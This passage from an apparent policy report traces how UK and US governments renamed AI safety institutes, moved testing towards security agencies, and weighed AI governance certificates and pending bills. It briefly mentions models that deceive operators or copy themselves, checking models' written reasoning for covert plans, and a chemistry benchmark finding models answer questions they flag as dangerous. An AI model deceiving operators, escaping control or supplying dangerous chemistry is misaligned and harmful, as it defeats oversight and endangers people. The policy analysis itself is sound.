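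Employer demand is harder to judge because most of the people describing it sell or hold the certificate. IAPP's report quotes an AIGP holder, an executive at the technology company HCLTech, who says the certificate "stands out when recruiting new staff". Training Camp claims in *Which AI Certifications Will Actually Matter in 2026* that IAPP's privacy certificates became "near-mandatory" after the European Union's data protection law took effect, and expects the AIGP to follow. It also cites an average salary of about $182,000 for holders, but many were probably experienced lawyers or privacy managers before they took the exam, so the figure does not show that the certificate raised anyone's pay.

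IAPP's survey suggests a more limited role for the certificate. Nearly all the organisations expected to need more people working on AI governance within a year, but only 8 per cent were recruiting AI governance professionals. Most will presumably give the work to existing staff, who may find the certificate most useful for persuading a manager that they can do the new work.

There is little evidence that credentials protect jobs. Privacy has the best-established certificates of any occupation working on AI harms, yet the median privacy team in an ISACA survey shrank from eight people to five in a year. Some of the staff who left these teams may have moved into AI governance, and the survey does not compare people with and without certificates.

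Publications protect a researcher's career more than they protect the researcher's current job. Leike could take his alignment research to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, but Gebru and Mitchell's standing in their field did not save their jobs at Google.

European law offers stronger protection, which comes with the position rather than a certificate. Organisations required to appoint a data protection officer must choose someone with expert knowledge, but the law does not specify a qualification. They may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. Similarly, under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms need their management body's approval to remove their head of compliance. Trust and safety managers at these platforms do not have this protection, regardless of their training.

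## How governments renamed and reassigned AI risks

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies test AI models, but neither can stop a company from releasing one. Their influence comes mostly from choosing what to test. When a government tests for a risk, it creates jobs for people who can measure that risk and gives their knowledge official standing, while specialists in other risks have to find another sponsor.

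### The British institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for the institute's early tests. One was *dual-use* abilities, which people can use for good or harm, such as knowledge of chemistry or hacking. Another was AI's impact on society, including biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological effects on users. The other two were how well safeguards withstood attack and whether people could lose control of a model that deceived its operators or copied itself. Specialists in trust and safety, responsible AI and alignment could all have worked under this mandate. But the institute was not a regulator and took no responsibility for release decisions.

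Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The table compares the two British mandates with the one the US government gave CAISI.

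| Risk | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | One of four priorities | Kept, with less emphasis | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named as priorities | Added | Not mentioned |
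| Hidden flaws in adversaries' models | Not named as a priority | Tests of models from any country | Included |

Kyle gave his reasons in a statement to Parliament ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He argued that the new name better described what the team had "always focussed on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on checking AI products and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said that some risks might come from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to understanding these risks.

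The claim of continuity is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed "biased outputs" and "systemic discrimination" among the subjects of early tests and suggested that the institute might build tools to look for bias in training data. Kyle may have been describing how staff spent their time, since the paper only said what the tests would "likely" cover. Freedom of speech was not one of the four priorities, so the institute lost little by giving it up. A few weeks earlier, Donald Trump had signed an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as the news service Context reported. The British wording may have been partly a signal to Washington, although Kyle did not give that as a reason.

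In 2023 the UK government promised that the institute would test new models before and after their release. Work on bias has since moved to other programmes, but Kyle's statement did not give them the same early access, so their researchers may have to wait until a model is on sale.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that attackers could exploit weaknesses in frontier models, so using them in defence could threaten national security. The government described the partnership as a way to assess risks, which is different from putting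 AI into weapons. Still, testers who rely on a military laboratory may find it awkward to criticise how the military uses AI.

The institute's later work supports Kyle's claim of continuity on alignment but not on bias. It still publishes alignment research, including a December 2026 report on how hard models are to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check that text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This could catch a model that deceives its operators, a danger the 2023 paper listed under loss of control. A narrow reading of "security" would have excluded this research.

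Some research on social effects survived too. The AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*. The 2023 paper had listed bias only as a social harm but persuasion as both a social harm and a dual-use ability, so researchers could continue the persuasion work under the new name. The institute also compares the hacking skills of openly available models with those of the best closed ones. It found that recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

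The institute has since moved closer to the centre of government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Researchers there have a better chance of reaching ministers than people running a fairness programme in a single department.

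### Removing "safety" and "fairness" in Washington

The American AI Safety Institute's remit began to change before it was renamed. In early March 2025 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent outside partners a new research agreement. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing the origin of content, work that trust and safety staff need to deal with deepfakes. Biometric Update links the new agreement to Trump's January order.

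NIST removed from its list of expected skills the names of two of the research areas behind the occupations in this contest, and replaced them with a politically defined problem. The agreement did not forbid anyone from studying these subjects, but such a list works much like an informal credential, because it shows universities and companies which of their experts the government wants.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, in June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for testing, and would make voluntary agreements with developers. It would lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical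 weapons", compare American and foreign models, and try to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

People can show that a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but loss of control of a far more capable model is a prediction, so the word "demonstrable" tends to exclude it. Bias is easy to demonstrate, yet the announcement doesn't mention it either, so the department wasn't choosing risks only by the quality of the evidence. Alignment researchers know how to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but the department included it only in connection with adversaries' systems.

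Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's "core mission" continuing under a new name. MacKenzie is right that the government kept an organisation that tests advanced models, which was not certain after Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But Carvao describes the mandate more accurately, because helping to resist foreign regulation is an unusual task for an independent tester.

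### A political definition of bias

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration likewise told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, according to Brookings, an American think tank. Google had organised its 2025 responsibility report around this voluntary guide. Trump also signed an order that bars federal agencies from buying chatbots that show partisan bias. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order's definition of partisan bias includes diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism".

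The administration has a more serious argument than that slogan suggests. Developers do build values into a model when they fine-tune it, and few voters have any say in which ones. A government can reasonably refuse to buy a chatbot that favours one party. People also disagree about what counts as "misinformation", and conservatives had complained for years that platforms used the label against them.

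Brookings replied that telling companies which ideas their models must not promote looks like censorship from above. This is a strong objection because the order singles out ideas associated with the left as examples of bias, although a model could just as easily lean right.

The government still cared about bias, but it had changed what the word meant and who would judge it. Responsible AI staff look for differences in how a system treats groups of people. Under the purchasing order, federal agencies have to decide whether a system favours a political opinion. The two definitions can conflict. If a team corrects a model that keeps recommending men for engineering jobs, a suspicious buyer could call the correction ideological. The order applies only to companies that sell to the government, but those include many of the largest developers, and they may not want to maintain a separate model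 for one customer.

### Visas for people who moderated content

The administration also used immigration rules against people who had worked in trust and safety. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had sent a cable telling consular officers to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for work in areas such as misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. If they found that an applicant had been responsible for or complicit in censoring protected expression in the United States, they were to seek a finding that the applicant was ineligible.

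A past job in moderation is therefore grounds for a closer look, not automatic refusal. The department said it did not want foreigners to come to the country to work as censors. A government may decide whom to admit, and foreign moderators can affect what Americans read. But "complicit" is a vague word for someone who enforced a company's rules, and officers have little way to check what an applicant removed. Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who works in trust and safety, told NPR that the policy mistakenly treated the field as censorship, when much of its work protects children and prevents fraud.

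Under the guidance, experience that should help an applicant get a job may now keep that applicant out of the country. The guidance also conflicts with policy in Britain and the European Union. Britain added fraud and child abuse to its institute's work the same year, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to employ compliance staff, a category the cable flagged for scrutiny.

### Security agencies take over the tests

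On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a category called the "covered frontier model". Whether a model belongs in this category depends on only one of the dangers that AI safety researchers study, "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Three agencies share the job of building classified tests for these capabilities and deciding how well a model must perform to qualify: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult NIST, among others. The NSA's director makes the final designation after consulting several officials, including CISA's director and the president's science adviser.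 The order does not name NIST's director among them.

The designation has limited consequences because the arrangement is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval. The NSA can define the dangerous category and decide which models fall into it, but it can't use the designation to stop a launch.

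There are good reasons to put security agencies in charge of this test. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for a rural hospital or a local bank, and early access gives defenders time to repair them. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than almost anyone at NIST. Publishing the tests could also show attackers what the government knows and let developers train their models to pass. IAPS, a think tank, published supportive reactions from its staff, one of whom argued that the order lays institutional foundations for dealing with more capable systems later.

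Classified results, however, leave the public with little except faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI output on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence. Secrecy also restricts who can do the work, because a researcher without a security clearance cannot examine or repeat the tests. This is closure in Weber's sense, and a clearance controls entry far more strictly than any of the AI certificates do. A university specialist in alignment or fairness could not join the debate over the threshold simply by publishing a better method.

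The order also directs the government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, and directs officials to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects software flaws. It contains no similar instruction for alignment or responsible AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. That is broadly right, though the order deals at least as much with attacks that AI could carry out. The narrow category leaves gaps, because it excludes a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but is mediocre at hacking. It also excludes a model that deceives its operators, unless that model is good at hacking too. The 30-day period comes before a planned release, so it does not fit a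 model that a company intends to keep for its own staff, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

By late August the NSA had a key role in the testing programme and wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, so outsiders could not tell whether those with the most worrying models had volunteered.

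### What happened to the civilian testers

CAISI struggled while the NSA's role grew. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely models behaved, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

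In September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under two years. Some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Alignment researchers had used "superintelligence" for systems much more capable than people, and feared losing control of them. Applying the word to every chatbot makes it harder to discuss that risk separately.

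Control of the centre was also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials would answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Google's staff had a similar argument when the company moved its testers to the division that handles lobbying. In both cases the testers moved closer to powerful people who had political reasons to prefer some results to others.

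The centre's staff still had some influence over which dangers were tested. In October Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were correct about half the time, and the best about two thirds of the time. The models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dangerous.

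This last result is useful because it separates two possible failures. A model that does not recognise a dangerous question needs more knowledge of chemistry. If it recognises the danger and answers anyway, its developers need to change how they train it to behave. DualChem found many failures of the second kind, which are an alignment problem even though chemists wrote the test. Scale's head of policy said the government should interpret such results and make the decisions, which would be difficult for an agency with a small budget and no permanent director.

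### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to return the work to civilians, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would give the most power to people who test for dangerous capabilities, because a bad result could keep a product off the market. Compliance lawyers inside companies would probably gain power too, because companies would need someone to assemble the evidence for approval. The danger, as with the Digital Services Act, is that the regulator ends up checking documents more closely than models.

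The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would suit alignment researchers especially well, because evaluators on the premises could follow a model through training and see how staff use it internally. A test just before release comes too late for either. But the evaluators could grow too friendly with the companies they work in, or hope for jobs there. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A company that had to pay for a break-in by its own AI agents would have a financial reason to listen to the people trying to prevent one. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would create work for anyone who can measure them reliably.

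Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators would still matter because the government could block a dangerous model, but they would have no fixed rule against which to judge a company. Decisions would therefore depend more on the judgement of the regulator's officials and the experts they trusted. The lack of fixed standards would also make the law easier to adapt as the technology changed.

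All three bills would need far more qualified evaluators than a centre with $10 million a year can employ. Many people with the right experience work for AI companies, the British institute or nonprofits such as METR, so the alignment community would probably supply much of the staff. Responsible AI specialists have better prospects under a separate Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights bill, which the Congressional Research Service mentions among those that would require testing before deployment. The bill addresses discrimination by automated systems, so companies would need people who can compare how a system treats different groups.

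None of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws, so trust and safety staff and clinicians would keep the work that the states' companion chatbot laws have given them.
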